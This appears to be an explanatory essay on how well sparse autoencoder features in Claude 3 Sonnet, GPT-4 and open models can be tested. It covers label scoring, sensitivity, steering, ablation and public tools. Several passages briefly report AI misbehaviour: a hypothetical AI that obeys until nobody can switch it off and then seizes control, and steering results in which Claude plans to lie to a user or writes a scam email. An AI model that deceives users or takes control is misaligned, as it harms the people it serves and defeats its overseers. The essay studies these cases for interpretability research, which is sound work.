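- a company that buys another in a "bait-and-switch" and owns everything once the deal is complete
- a business that promises to improve the world and brings in advertising after it dominates the market
- a prosecutor who may go back on a promise after the accused has confessed
- an organization that used free labor to spread its product, apparently before changing course
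- a woman who might abandon the speaker "as soon as things went her way"

None of these fragments mentions an AI, so "Treacherous turns", in a paper about AI safety, arguably suggests more than the examples support. The appendix label is closer but still inexact, because the prosecutor may not have had a hidden goal. "Going back on one's word after gaining the advantage" would fit all five excerpts at least as well.

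Five excerpts from the top 20 cannot show that the feature is inactive when an AI betrays someone. Such stories may be rare in the public collections, or may activate the feature slightly less strongly than corporate takeovers do. Both labels could also be right, since "Treacherous turns" may be a short name for a general pattern that includes AIs. The excerpts do show that the feature isn't limited to AI. Choosing between the labels would require testing the feature on new text that only one of them fits.

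| New text | "Treacherous turns", by an AI | "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event" | Going back on one's word after gaining the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI promises to obey until nobody can switch it off, then seizes control | Active | Active, if "people" includes AIs | Active |
| A shop promises low prices and raises them when its last rival closes | Silent | Unclear | Active |
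| A spy admits her mission after her arrest | Silent | Active | Silent |
| An AI attacks people from the first page of a story | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Someone with access to the model and the autoencoder could run several versions of each text and compare the results with the columns, but this can't be done in the browser.

Feature 34M/19922975 has a similar problem. The appendix describes it as "Expressions of empathy or relating to someone else's experience" and lists it under deception and social manipulation. The main text calls it an empathy or "yeah, me too" feature. Its printed excerpts include people saying that they also drink, also have braces and are also Jewish, which fits "me too" much better than empathy. The excerpts don't show whether the feature responds to comforting someone after a death.

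### Scoring labels on active and silent text

Researchers now usually score labels automatically, with a language model as the evaluator. Most methods include text on which the feature is silent.

| Method | What the evaluator gets | Its task |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and some text | Predict the activation at each token |
| Detection | The label and a mix of active and silent passages | Pick out the passages that fit the label |
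| Fuzzing | The label and passages with some tokens marked | Decide whether the marked tokens fit the label |
| Intruder detection | Several active passages and one silent one, with no label | Find the silent one |

In simulation, the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. For detection and fuzzing, one common score is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and silent examples. If *d* is the group where the feature is silent and the concept absent, an evaluator that applied the label perfectly would get

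$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{d}{c+d}\right)$$

The first fraction is specificity. The second is close to 1 for any rare concept, because random text on which the feature is inactive almost never contains the concept. In the opening example, a million tokens contain on average one correct activation, 99 misses and 999,900 tokens with neither. The balanced accuracy is 99.995%, even though the feature activates on only 1% of the concept's occurrences. Adding random inactive text to a test therefore doesn't make it measure sensitivity. It does help detect labels that fit almost any text, but a label like "stop" for the "don't stop" feature would pass easily.

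Silent text has to be close to the concept to expose such a label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a design that includes some. One language model writes a description from up to ten top activating examples and five from each quarter of the feature's activations. A second model then judges text from separate articles:

- up to 50 examples on which the feature is active, spread over the four quarters
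- 50 random examples on which it is inactive
- up to 50 harder examples on which it is inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction is active

For the "don't stop" feature, the harder examples might include "bus stop" or "stop it", where the label "stop" would wrongly predict an activation. Scores on these examples can show that a label is too broad, but they still don't measure sensitivity, because the researchers choose how many to include.

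Browser users could try a rough version of this with two neighbouring Claude 3 Sonnet features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge and the one for "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges. They would mix passages from the two features' pages, hide which page each came from, and try to sort them using only the labels. Failure would suggest that at least one label was too loose. The result would be hard to interpret exactly, because a passage on one page might also activate the other feature.

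In 2024, Anthropic developed a similar test called the "sort eval", which it describes on its Transformer Circuits Thread. The test uses a feature's strongest examples to predict which other text activates the feature. Anthropic developed it because autoencoders contain clusters of closely related features that are active in different contexts. One version of the score gives more weight to strong activations, so it would not reveal much about weak ones.

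Intruder detection tests a feature without using a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the evaluator sees four passages on which the feature is active, all from the same tenth of its activation range, and one on which it is inactive, with random tokens highlighted so that it looks like the others. The evaluator has to pick out the inactive passage, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time. A high score means that the active passages have something in common, and scores for each tenth show whether this holds when the feature is only weakly active. The feature may still be inactive on other passages that have the same thing in common.

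A good score can also come from how researchers build the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public site with feature pages for open models. The site cuts its active examples around the strongest token, so that token is at the exact centre in 91.3% of them. Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and answers yes whenever the centre token is marked. For 500 random GPT-2 small features, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

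Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, because the site hadn't stored them. When the marks on silent examples were placed at random instead, the rule scored 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. There was no sign that the language models used the shortcut, though only 16 items per model could have revealed it. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score possible without the label. On ordinary text cut at random points, one commercial model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when it got the right labels and at 0.013 when it got shuffled ones. The labels evidently contained real information, though the correlation was modest.

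*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the testing pipeline, which is another reason scores from different papers are hard to compare. It also scores detection differently, by how well the evaluator ranks passages that activate the feature above those that don't. A score of 0.85 for one company's labels would mean little without the details of the test.

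### Measured sensitivity in open models

The most direct measurements of sensitivity do not use labels. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 activating examples for each feature, ten of them top activating. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, asked it for ten new texts with the same properties, and counted how many activated the feature.

In a dictionary of about 1 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B, most features scored well. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. Each feature was tested on ten texts, so chance may explain some of the 82. If every feature had an 80% chance of being active on each text, about 44 would be active on half or fewer, but almost none would be active on a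 fifth or fewer. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 23.

To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, human annotators rated 62 that had failed to activate a feature. These were mixed with real activating texts and texts for unrelated features, and the annotators didn't know which was which. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, and judged only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated to the feature.

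Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at 1 million. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" does not activate when a narrower one such as "algebra" does. If the decline continued to Anthropic's 34 million features or OpenAI's 16 million, their averages would be lower, but nobody has published those averages.

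There are two reasons to think these figures are too high. First, Tian and colleagues kept only features that had at least 15 activations in 2 million tokens and stayed active on at least 90% of their own shortened examples. This removed 79% of the features from the 1-million dictionaries, including all the rare ones. Second, they measured sensitivity to text resembling the examples, which treats the label as if it were perfect. The "don't stop" feature could score 100% on new sentences containing "don't stop" and still not activate on almost all the text its label "stop" covers. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

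*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often features stay active when a text is paraphrased. It tests TopK autoencoders, the type OpenAI uses, mainly on GPT-2. When dictionary size and the number of active features increased together, the share of rare features that stayed active fell from 0.650 to 0.585. For common features, the share fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956.

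They then varied the two settings separately. Raising *k*, the number of features kept at each token, from 32 to 128 lowered the figure for rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size made almost no difference. This is because a feature that only just makes the top *k* can lose its place when a paraphrase slightly changes the scores. Features closest to that cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6% of the time. A feature may also rightly drop out if it represents the wording that the paraphrase changed.

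The two studies disagree about the cause. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with larger dictionaries and rose with more active features. Huang and colleagues found that dictionary size hardly mattered and that more active features lowered sensitivity, at least for rare features. Both results may be right within their own range, because Huang and colleagues used dictionaries of only 3,072 to 12,288 features and defined sensitivity differently.

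Neither study measured sensitivity for features as uncommon as the ones a browser is most likely to show, such as a feature for a single bridge or a particular kind of betrayal. The "rare" features in the paraphrase study are active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, at least 200 times as often as the average live feature in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

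## Whether a readable feature affects the model

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic warn in an appendix that dataset examples "do not establish causal links to model behaviors". They looked for such links by changing features while Claude 3 Sonnet ran.

### How steering works

The researchers take the vector **x** at Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer and split it into two parts, the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error, which is everything the reconstruction misses. They set one feature's activation in the reconstruction to a fixed value *c* and leave the other features alone. Then they add the unchanged error back and run the later layers on the result. They repeat this at every token.

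Keeping the error matters because the reconstruction can miss up to about a third of the variance in the model's activity. If the later layers ran on the reconstruction alone, the output would change even without steering, and nobody could tell which changes came from the feature.

Because the error and the other features stay the same, most of the terms cancel:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - a_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

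Here *a* is the feature's natural activation and **d** is its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. In the earlier example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature has an activation of 5 on the token "Bridge". If its maximum is 8 (both numbers are invented), setting it to 10 times its maximum means a value of 80, so steering adds 75 units of **d** at that token. At a token where the feature has an activation of 0, steering adds all 80.

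The encoder has almost no role in steering. Where the feature is inactive, the formula adds the same vector regardless of the text. A steering experiment therefore tests the decoder's direction, while a feature page shows when the encoder responds. The encoder and decoder have separate weights, so a label that fits one may not fit the other. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point in support of their results, noting that they chose each label from texts where the feature was active, then steered on texts where it was inactive, and the effects still matched the label.

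The researchers typically try values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum. A negative value, which a feature never reaches on its own, pushes the vector the opposite way. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model usually breaks down and may repeat one token indefinitely.

To get interesting results from steering, Anthropic's researchers typically had to set a feature beyond any value they had observed in the training data. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, whereas steering changes only one. That is plausible, but if a feature has a visible effect only at several times its natural maximum, its effect in ordinary use might be small or might depend on other features. Outsiders also can't judge how large a change 10 times the maximum is, because Anthropic scales the activation vectors so that their average squared length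 equals the number of dimensions, and it hasn't published that number.

### What the steering transcripts show

Templeton and colleagues describe steering as "remarkably effective" and print or describe results for many features. The table gives some of them.

| Feature | Setting, as a multiple of the maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Claude identifies itself as the bridge |
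| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Claude mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Code error | 3 | Claude invents an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 | Claude ignores a bug and gives the output of the corrected program |
| Addition | 5 | Claude answers that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |
| Scam emails | 10 | Claude writes an email asking for $1,000,000 |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Claude reveals a word that it had claimed to forget |
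| Dialogue speakers and assistants | −2 | Claude calls itself a person |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Claude alternates between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

The addition result is among the most convincing. A large push in a random direction might well make Claude get the calculation wrong, but there is no obvious reason for the wrong answer to be 3. The feature's label predicts that mistake. Claude also said that the function returned the sum of its inputs, although the code multiplied them.

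Raising and lowering the code error feature also both changed Claude's output. With the feature set to −5 and an extra line marker at the end of the prompt, Claude even rewrote the function without the bug. Templeton and colleagues call this example "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt. They don't say how easily the effect disappears in most of the other transcripts.

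Readers don't learn how many prompts and strengths the researchers tried for each feature, or how often steering did nothing or produced something unrelated to the label. They also don't learn whether a printed transcript was the only output or the best of several. If steering a feature has the expected effect only one time in ten, a researcher who tries four prompts at five strengths each has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>), and the resulting transcript would look the same as one for a feature that worked every time.

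How much a single transcript shows depends on what Claude does without steering. Claude would almost never call itself a bridge, so one transcript is enough to show that the feature's direction can cause this. The scam email is weaker evidence. Without steering, Claude refused the prompt "Write an email asking someone to send money to me". But many people have an innocent reason to ask for money, and a model that picks its words partly at random might refuse such a request once and accept it the next time. The difference between one steered output and one unsteered output could therefore be partly luck. With 20 outputs at each setting, a reader could compare the refusal rates.

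The negative settings also don't show what happens when a feature is absent. Setting the code error feature to −5 times its maximum gives it a value far below zero, which the autoencoder would never produce by itself. Claude might miss the bug only at such a negative value, and might still report the error at zero.

Templeton and colleagues caution that the hatred feature result does not mean Claude would write racist abuse in normal operation. They compare steering to forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist strongly. The same caution applies to the scam email and to the secrecy feature, which at 5 times its maximum led Claude to plan, in its working notes, to lie to the user. These transcripts show that the model can produce the behavior and that one direction in its activity can bring it out, but not that the secrecy feature would be active if Claude lied on its own.

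### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. It was no longer available by 3 June. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Aizi referred to the "recently-departed Golden Gate Claude" and praised the features for making such interventions possible.

For this one feature, the demonstration filled a large gap in the paper by letting users choose the prompts. They could ask about cooking, tax or grief, see whether the bridge came up, and record failures as well as successes. As a control, anyone could send the same prompt to the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet, which was in commercial use at the time. If a user had tried 30 unrelated prompts and the steered version had brought up the bridge every time, the true rate for such prompts would probably have been above 90%, since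 a 90% rate would produce 30 successes in a row only about 4% of the time.

Users could also test the label by checking what else the steered model mentioned, which a feature page does not allow. The model should have mentioned the Eiffel Tower too if the direction stood for landmarks in general, or Alcatraz and the cable cars without the bridge if it stood for San Francisco.

However, users had to trust Anthropic's account that the feature was responsible. A hidden instruction to talk about the bridge, or extra training on text about it, could have produced similar conversations. There is no reason to suspect either, but nobody outside Anthropic could look inside the model to rule them out.

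The Golden Gate Claude experiment also couldn't show when the feature is active in the ordinary model, or how sensitive it is, because steering fixes the feature's value at every token regardless of the text. It couldn't show what the feature contributes when Claude answers a normal question about San Francisco either. To learn that, users would have needed to set the feature to zero in conversations where it was already active.

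Golden Gate Claude also tested a feature that Anthropic had chosen and that had an unusually simple meaning. Outsiders can learn little from its success about the feature that Anthropic calls "Treacherous turns", whose label is much harder to define. An equivalent public test of that feature would have been more informative, though Anthropic would have had good reasons not to run one.

### Comparison with directions built from a few examples

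Anthropic's researchers built some directions without the autoencoder, by subtracting activity on negative examples from activity on positive ones. These directions can also steer a model. Researchers call such directions steering vectors and used them before they had sparse autoencoders.

Templeton and colleagues compared steering vectors with features on seven concepts, using only a few examples for each. They measured activity at the last token of each example and adjusted the steering strength by hand, raising it when nothing changed and lowering it when the output turned to nonsense.

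| Concept | Feature | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Worked | Worked about as well |
| Agreement | Worked | Worked about as well |
| Secrecy | Worked | Failed |
| Sycophancy | Worked | Failed |
| Code errors | Worked | Failed |
| Self-improving AI | Worked | Failed |
| Developing methamphetamine | Worked | Failed |

The five failures are a partial control for the steering transcripts. They show that steering in a direction loosely connected with secrecy or code errors does not always produce the effect, so the feature's exact direction matters.

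As a test of which method works better, though, the comparison favours features by design, because the researchers included only concepts for which feature steering had already succeeded. Suppose that each method works on 40% of concepts, independently of the other. If researchers pick seven concepts on which features work, they should expect steering vectors to work on about three, and would see two or fewer about 42% of the time. The published result is therefore compatible with the two methods being equally good. A fair test would start from a list of concepts that nobody had yet tried to steer.

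Templeton and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They judged the outputs by eye and did not search over strengths systematically. Steering vectors might also do as well as features, or better, when researchers have more than a few examples, as they often would in practice. Templeton and colleagues expect the main advantage of features to be revealing concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, they noticed that the internal conflict feature was active just before Claude falsely agreed to forget a word, and they say they might not have predicted it.

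### Casper's critique

On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next autoencoder paper would and would not do. When the paper came out, he wrote in *EIS XIII* (2024) that it was "full of brilliant experiments and interesting insights" but had fallen short of his expectations. He was beginning to worry that "safety washing", or presenting work as more useful for safety than it is, explained Anthropic's recent interpretability research better than practical safety work did.

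Templeton and colleagues claim less than this charge suggests. They write that their work does not show that any features are useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful. A reader who shares Casper's concern could still reply that the steering transcripts are more memorable than this caveat. The paper's only comparison with another steering method is the one with seven concepts, and it does not test features against an existing tool on a practical task.

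A commenter on *EIS XIII* partly disagreed with Casper, finding it reasonable for Anthropic to establish one kind of robustness and leave the rest for later. The commenter would be more likely to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on testing robustness within a year. Anthropic's July 2024 follow-up on sensitivity was a start, though it concerned when features are active rather than how they affect the model.

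The commenter also pointed out that independent researchers can run some of the missing experiments but cannot repeat the work at Anthropic's scale. This is a fair defence of the method, since outsiders can test steering on smaller open models, but it doesn't cover claims about particular features of Claude 3 Sonnet. Only Anthropic can check, for example, whether the scam email feature works on just a third of prompts.

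### Ablation and attribution

Steering forces a feature to an unusual value, while ablation sets it to zero at one token to show what it contributed at its natural value.

Templeton and colleagues did this for every active feature on two of the prompts described earlier. They measured how strongly Claude preferred "sad" to "happy" on the prompt that ends "John feels", and "Sacramento" to "Albany" on the prompt about Kobe Bryant and the state capital.

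Ablation is slow because each feature at each token needs its own run. With up to 300 active features per token and about 15 tokens, the Kobe Bryant prompt could need around 4,500 runs. Attribution, the estimate that the researchers also used to search for features, takes much less computation. Across the two prompts, its correlation with the measured effect of ablation was about 0.81, compared with 0.12 for activation strength. Squaring these correlations shows that, in a straight-line fit, attribution accounts for about 66% of the variation in effects and activation strength for about 1.4%.

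In the John prompt, ablating the features for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effects. Several features for the start of the text had the highest average activation. Next came the feature for wanting to be alone, followed by features for the "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone". The ablations suggest that Claude had already begun to infer John's mood, though someone who looked only at activation might conclude that it was mostly tracking the wording.

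In the Kobe Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest effect, while only three of the ten most active features were. The Los Angeles feature was the 162nd most active but was among the five with the largest effect.

The researchers also checked whether these features affected the answer or were merely related to the subject. They changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, for which the expected answer begins with "Boston". The features for Kobe Bryant and the Los Angeles Lakers still had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalry and competition. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. This is good evidence that the features play different roles in different questions, which can't be learned just by reading the text that activates them.

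The study is small, and the result depends on which alternative word the researchers compare with the answer. With some alternatives, they found less obviously relevant features, such as ones for trivia questions in general. They suspect that these features lead Claude to name a city rather than finish the sentence some other way.

A low ablation effect also does not prove that a feature is useless. The feature might influence words other than the two being compared. Other features might also carry the same information, as with the San Francisco features in Anthropic's largest dictionary, so removing one changes very little while the others stay active. The correlation of 0.12 therefore means that strong activation is a poor guide to a feature's effect on one particular choice of word. It is unknown whether it is an equally poor guide over a whole conversation.

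### OpenAI's remark about its visualizer

Gao and colleagues write that, anecdotally, "ablation effects often are interpretable (see our visualizer)". The visualizer covers GPT-2 small and GPT-4, so a reader might think the remark applies to both.

The evidence in the paper comes from GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues report that the effects of ablating its features could typically be predicted from what activated them. One feature is active inside quotation marks, especially nested ones, and makes the closing marks more likely. When the researchers set a profanity feature to negative values, GPT-2 produced significantly less profanity, although it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt.

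They also measured how widely the effects of ablation spread. They removed one feature at a time and recorded the change δ in the model's score for every token in its vocabulary, at the current position and later ones, 16 positions in all. They subtracted the median change at each position, since adding the same amount to every score makes no difference to the output. Then they calculated

$$\text{share affected} = \frac{1}{16V} \cdot \frac{\left(\sum |\delta|\right)^2}{\sum \delta^2}$$

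where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. If 100 scores change by the same amount and the others stay put, the second fraction equals 100, so it works as an effective count of affected scores.

The share of token scores affected was 10% to 14% for features of GPT-2 small and 60% for single numbers from the residual stream, close to the roughly 64% that random changes would give. Features therefore have much more focused effects than the raw numbers do. But GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 10% is still roughly 5,000 tokens at each position. A focused effect may also be hard to interpret, because the measure counts how many scores change without checking whether the affected words relate to the feature's label.

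The remark is therefore supported for GPT-2 small, where anyone can repeat the ablations, but no published evidence supports it for GPT-4. If the GPT-4 pages display ablation effects, readers could compare each feature's activating text with the words it makes more likely. They would learn more than they could from the text alone, but they still couldn't test a new prompt.

### Readable features in untrained models

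All these tests assume that a readable feature at least reflects something the model has learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, and still found readable features.

An autoencoder could find a feature for the word "bridge" even in an untrained transformer that has learned nothing about bridges, because the transformer still gives every occurrence of a token the same starting vector. Its random layers also tend to turn similar passages into similar vectors. Text itself has sparse patterns too, since most words and phrases appear in only a small fraction of passages.

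The finding led to a discussion titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE news*, which compared it to the "dead salmon" experiment, a well-known warning in which a brain scanner seemed to detect activity in a dead fish. One objection was that the test was not new, because researchers had trained autoencoders on random weights since Anthropic's first paper on the subject in 2023. Another was that trained models have features that untrained ones lack, such as one that clearly tracks position in the text.

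Both objections are reasonable, but neither solves the problem for the browsers. Anthropic's 2023 control used a one-layer model. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons but reported no comparison with an untrained copy of the model. A single positional feature shows that some features depend on training, but not how many.

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small's activity and on random numbers. For GPT-2 small, each doubling of the dictionary removed roughly 16% of the error that a larger dictionary can remove, compared with about 3% for the random numbers. So GPT-2 small's activity has far more structure than noise does. But an untrained transformer reading real text does not produce pure noise, so this experiment can't distinguish structure the model learned from structure already in the text.

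Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the pages from a trained model are readable, compared with 70% of the pages from an untrained one. If a reader gets a random page from one of the two models and finds it readable, the probability that it came from the trained model rises only from 50% to 53%. Readability alone would then be almost no evidence of learning.

A feature's examples can be better evidence when they share a subject rather than just a phrase. The five excerpts that Anthropic prints for the Golden Gate Bridge feature all contain the bridge's full name, so a network could group them without having learned anything about San Francisco. The feature also responds to the bridge in Chinese and Greek text, which is much harder to explain that way. Its effect in steering is also much harder to explain that way, because steering an untrained model in any direction produces gibberish.

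As far as is known, readers can see only the activating text for GPT-4's features, so they should give more weight to pages whose passages share an idea but no particular word. In OpenAI's example about flawed people and things, the passages on a toddler's bad days and on software with "warts" have almost no vocabulary in common, so a network with random weights would be unlikely to group them.

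## What outsiders can test when weights or live queries are available

Fixed feature pages give outsiders very little access. Some groups also run a service that passes a visitor's own text through a model, and others publish the weights of both the model and the autoencoder. Outsiders have had both kinds of access for smaller models, including GPT-2 small, which OpenAI covered in the same paper as GPT-4, but their only such access to the features of Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 has been the brief Golden Gate Claude demonstration.

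### One claim at three levels of access

Templeton and colleagues claim that feature 1M/1013764 in Claude 3 Sonnet detects errors in code. A reader of a fixed page can count how many of the highlighted tokens mark a mistake, but can't add a correct program to see whether the feature stays inactive.

Readers could run their own programs through a live service. A good test would use pairs of programs identical except for one bug. In an invented example, the feature is active on 40 of 50 faulty programs and on 5 of the 50 corrected ones. Its sensitivity to these bugs is then 80%, with a Wilson interval of 67% to 89%, and its false alarm rate on correct programs is 10%, with an interval of 4% to 21%.

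The specificity depends on how common bugs are. If the feature is active on a share *h* of faulty programs and a share *r* of correct ones, and a share *q* of all programs are faulty, then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{h\,q}{h\,q + r\,(1-q)}$$

The same feature has a specificity figure of 89% in the test set, where half the programs are faulty, and 7% in a collection where one program in 100 is faulty. An outsider who reports a specificity figure from handmade programs should therefore also report what share of those programs are faulty.

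The reader could also test other explanations, such as that the feature responds to odd spellings in code rather than to errors. A program still runs when a variable is named "rihgt" throughout, so if the feature is active on that name, this explanation is probably right. A fixed page could provide this test only if it happened to include such a passage.

If the service also offers steering, the reader can count how often the invented error message appears for a correct program, with and without steering.

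With downloadable weights, outsiders could measure the feature's activity on code from before and after thousands of real bug fixes. They could also set the feature to zero where it is naturally active and see whether the model stops detecting the bug. They could search the whole dictionary for the other features that Templeton and colleagues suspect represent code errors.

| Question about the code error feature | Fixed pages | Live service | Downloadable weights |
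|---|---|---|---|
| Do the activations on show fall on errors? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it silent on correct programs that the outsider wrote? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How often is it active across a large body of code? | Only if the page gives a frequency | Only if the service allows bulk requests | Yes |
| Does steering it change the model's answers? | No | If the service offers steering | Yes |
| What does the model lose without it? | Only if the page shows ablation effects | If the service offers ablation | Yes |
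| Would a second training run find it again? | No | No | Yes, for the price of a training run |

Whatever their level of access, people would still have to agree on what counts as an error. An unfinished function, for example, might be a bug or work in progress.

### The GPT-2 small half of OpenAI's release

Gao and colleagues used the same training method on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, but outsiders got the means to repeat the work only for GPT-2 small. A sample program that OpenAI published with the autoencoders shows how little this takes. In a few dozen lines, the program

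- loads GPT-2 small and runs the sentence "This is an example of a prompt that" through it
- takes the vectors at layer 6
- loads the matching autoencoder, which has about 32,000 features
- computes the activation of every feature at every token
- rebuilds the vectors and prints how far they are from the originals

Anyone can replace the input sentence with their own. The program can also read from five places within a layer, including the output of the attention step and the residual stream at the layer's end. The paper's GPT-2 small results come from layer 8, so the release gives outsiders more to examine than the paper describes.

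Outsiders can recompute figures for the whole GPT-2 small dictionary, such as the share of dead features and the reconstruction error, but they have to take such figures on trust for GPT-4. Publishing the GPT-4 autoencoder alone would have helped little, because outsiders would have had no GPT-4 vectors to feed into it. It would also have revealed how many dimensions those vectors have, since each row of encoder weights has one number per dimension.

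### What researchers did with the GPT-2 small autoencoders

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ran the most direct outside check in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They tested whether the features represent a city's country separately from its continent.

They ran GPT-2 small on a prompt about one city, such as Paris, and replaced the values of selected features with their values for another city, such as Tokyo. If the selected features encode only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. A training procedure selected the features, so the result did not depend on how anyone interpreted their labels.

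Chaudhary and Geiger tested OpenAI's autoencoder, one by the researcher Joseph Bloom and two from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They compared these with swapping single numbers in the vector, which they call neurons, and with distributed alignment search. That method learns directions from labelled examples of the same task, so it gives an idea of the best achievable result. Each score in the table is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the country and one for keeping the continent.

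| What the researchers swapped | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single numbers in the vector | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's features | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom's features | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo Research's features (two autoencoders) | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |
| Directions learned for this task | 94 | 94 |

OpenAI's autoencoder did best of the four but no better overall than the raw numbers. At layer 1, swapping its features produced the right country 95% of the time but left the continent correct only 51% of the time. The score of 94 shows that GPT-2 small stores the two facts in separable directions, so the autoencoders failed to separate facts that the model keeps apart.

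The test covers only 40 cities, all with single-token names, and one pair of facts. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because Gao and colleagues measured other things when they found that features did better than single numbers in the residual stream. But a viewer page full of French cities could be convincing without any sign that the feature carries the continent as well as the country.

Other researchers have used the autoencoders as baselines. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) proposes a new design and compares it at layer 8 with OpenAI's autoencoder for that layer. The two have the same dictionary size (32,768 features) and the same number of active features per token (32). Both autoencoders in such a comparison must take the same vectors as input, so the GPT-4 autoencoder could not have been used.

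*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) used the same layer as OpenAI but trained eight new dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. Because the researchers had all eight dictionaries, they could map families of related features from one size to the next. The LessWrong comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries relied only on a printed list.

No outsider appears to have published a systematic test based on the GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet feature pages. Willison's description of feature 5140 and the LessWrong comparison come closest, but neither used a random sample or a scoring rule.

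### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, the public site for open models whose stored results Chen examined, is the main place where people who can't program can do more than read fixed pages. The site advertises a search over more than 50 million features and other directions. Visitors can search the labels or enter their own text, which the site runs through the model to find the features that respond most. Another tool lists the top features for each token. Anthropic kept its own version of such a tool internal.

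Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* covers the autoencoders from OpenAI's June 2024 paper. Like OpenAI's viewer, it has a button for random features, and it also runs text that visitors enter. One of the dictionaries on the site has 131,072 features, twice as many as OpenAI's viewer offers for GPT-4.

The search is a limited test of sensitivity because it returns only the features with the strongest activations. A feature missing from the results may still be weakly active. To check a particular feature, a visitor can use the test box on that feature's page.

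Several of the doubts about Anthropic's transcripts also don't apply to results from Neuronpedia's steering tool. It shows the default and steered models' replies together. Visitors can set the steering strength and the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. They can also fix the random seed so that someone else gets the same output, and share the result as a link. An outsider could therefore publish every reply with its settings, including the replies that steering didn't change.

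Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* describes tools suited to larger studies, including a programming interface to all of the site's features, labels and activations, and full downloads for some autoencoders. With a complete list of features, a researcher can draw a uniform sample without relying on a button to pick features at random.

Pages on an open site can still have gaps. *Follow the Features* (2026) selects training examples for language models according to the features they activate, and uses Neuronpedia to describe the most important ones. Three of the top four had no activation records. One of those three was labeled "possessive 's" but had no text to support it, and another had no label either. The paper also calls the cost of generating new labels a barrier. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can produce the missing examples.

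A live service also lasts only as long as someone runs it. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced an interface for exploring and steering Meta's Llama 3 8B. In February 2026 the company added a note that it had deprecated both the interface and the API, so researchers could no longer count on them to repeat their queries. A downloaded copy of an autoencoder doesn't depend on the company to keep a service running.

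### Open autoencoder suites

GPT-2 small is a poor substitute for Claude on most questions, especially for testing the claim about code errors. Larger open models now have ready-made autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* introduced a suite for the Gemma 2 models in July 2024, and the company announced a successor for Gemma 3 in December 2025. It says researchers used the first suite to study hallucination and to identify secrets contained in a model.

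The successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its autoencoders use a rule called JumpReLU, which keeps a feature's value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. The suite also includes transcoders, which predict the output of part of the model from its input. Researchers can use autoencoders to describe the contents of a vector and transcoders to help trace how one layer's features give rise to the next layer's. Some of the suite's networks span several layers to help with this tracing.

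Other suites cover Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the small Pythia models. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) used five autoencoder families to study 26 layers in seven models from five developers. The two 2024 browsers together cover three models.

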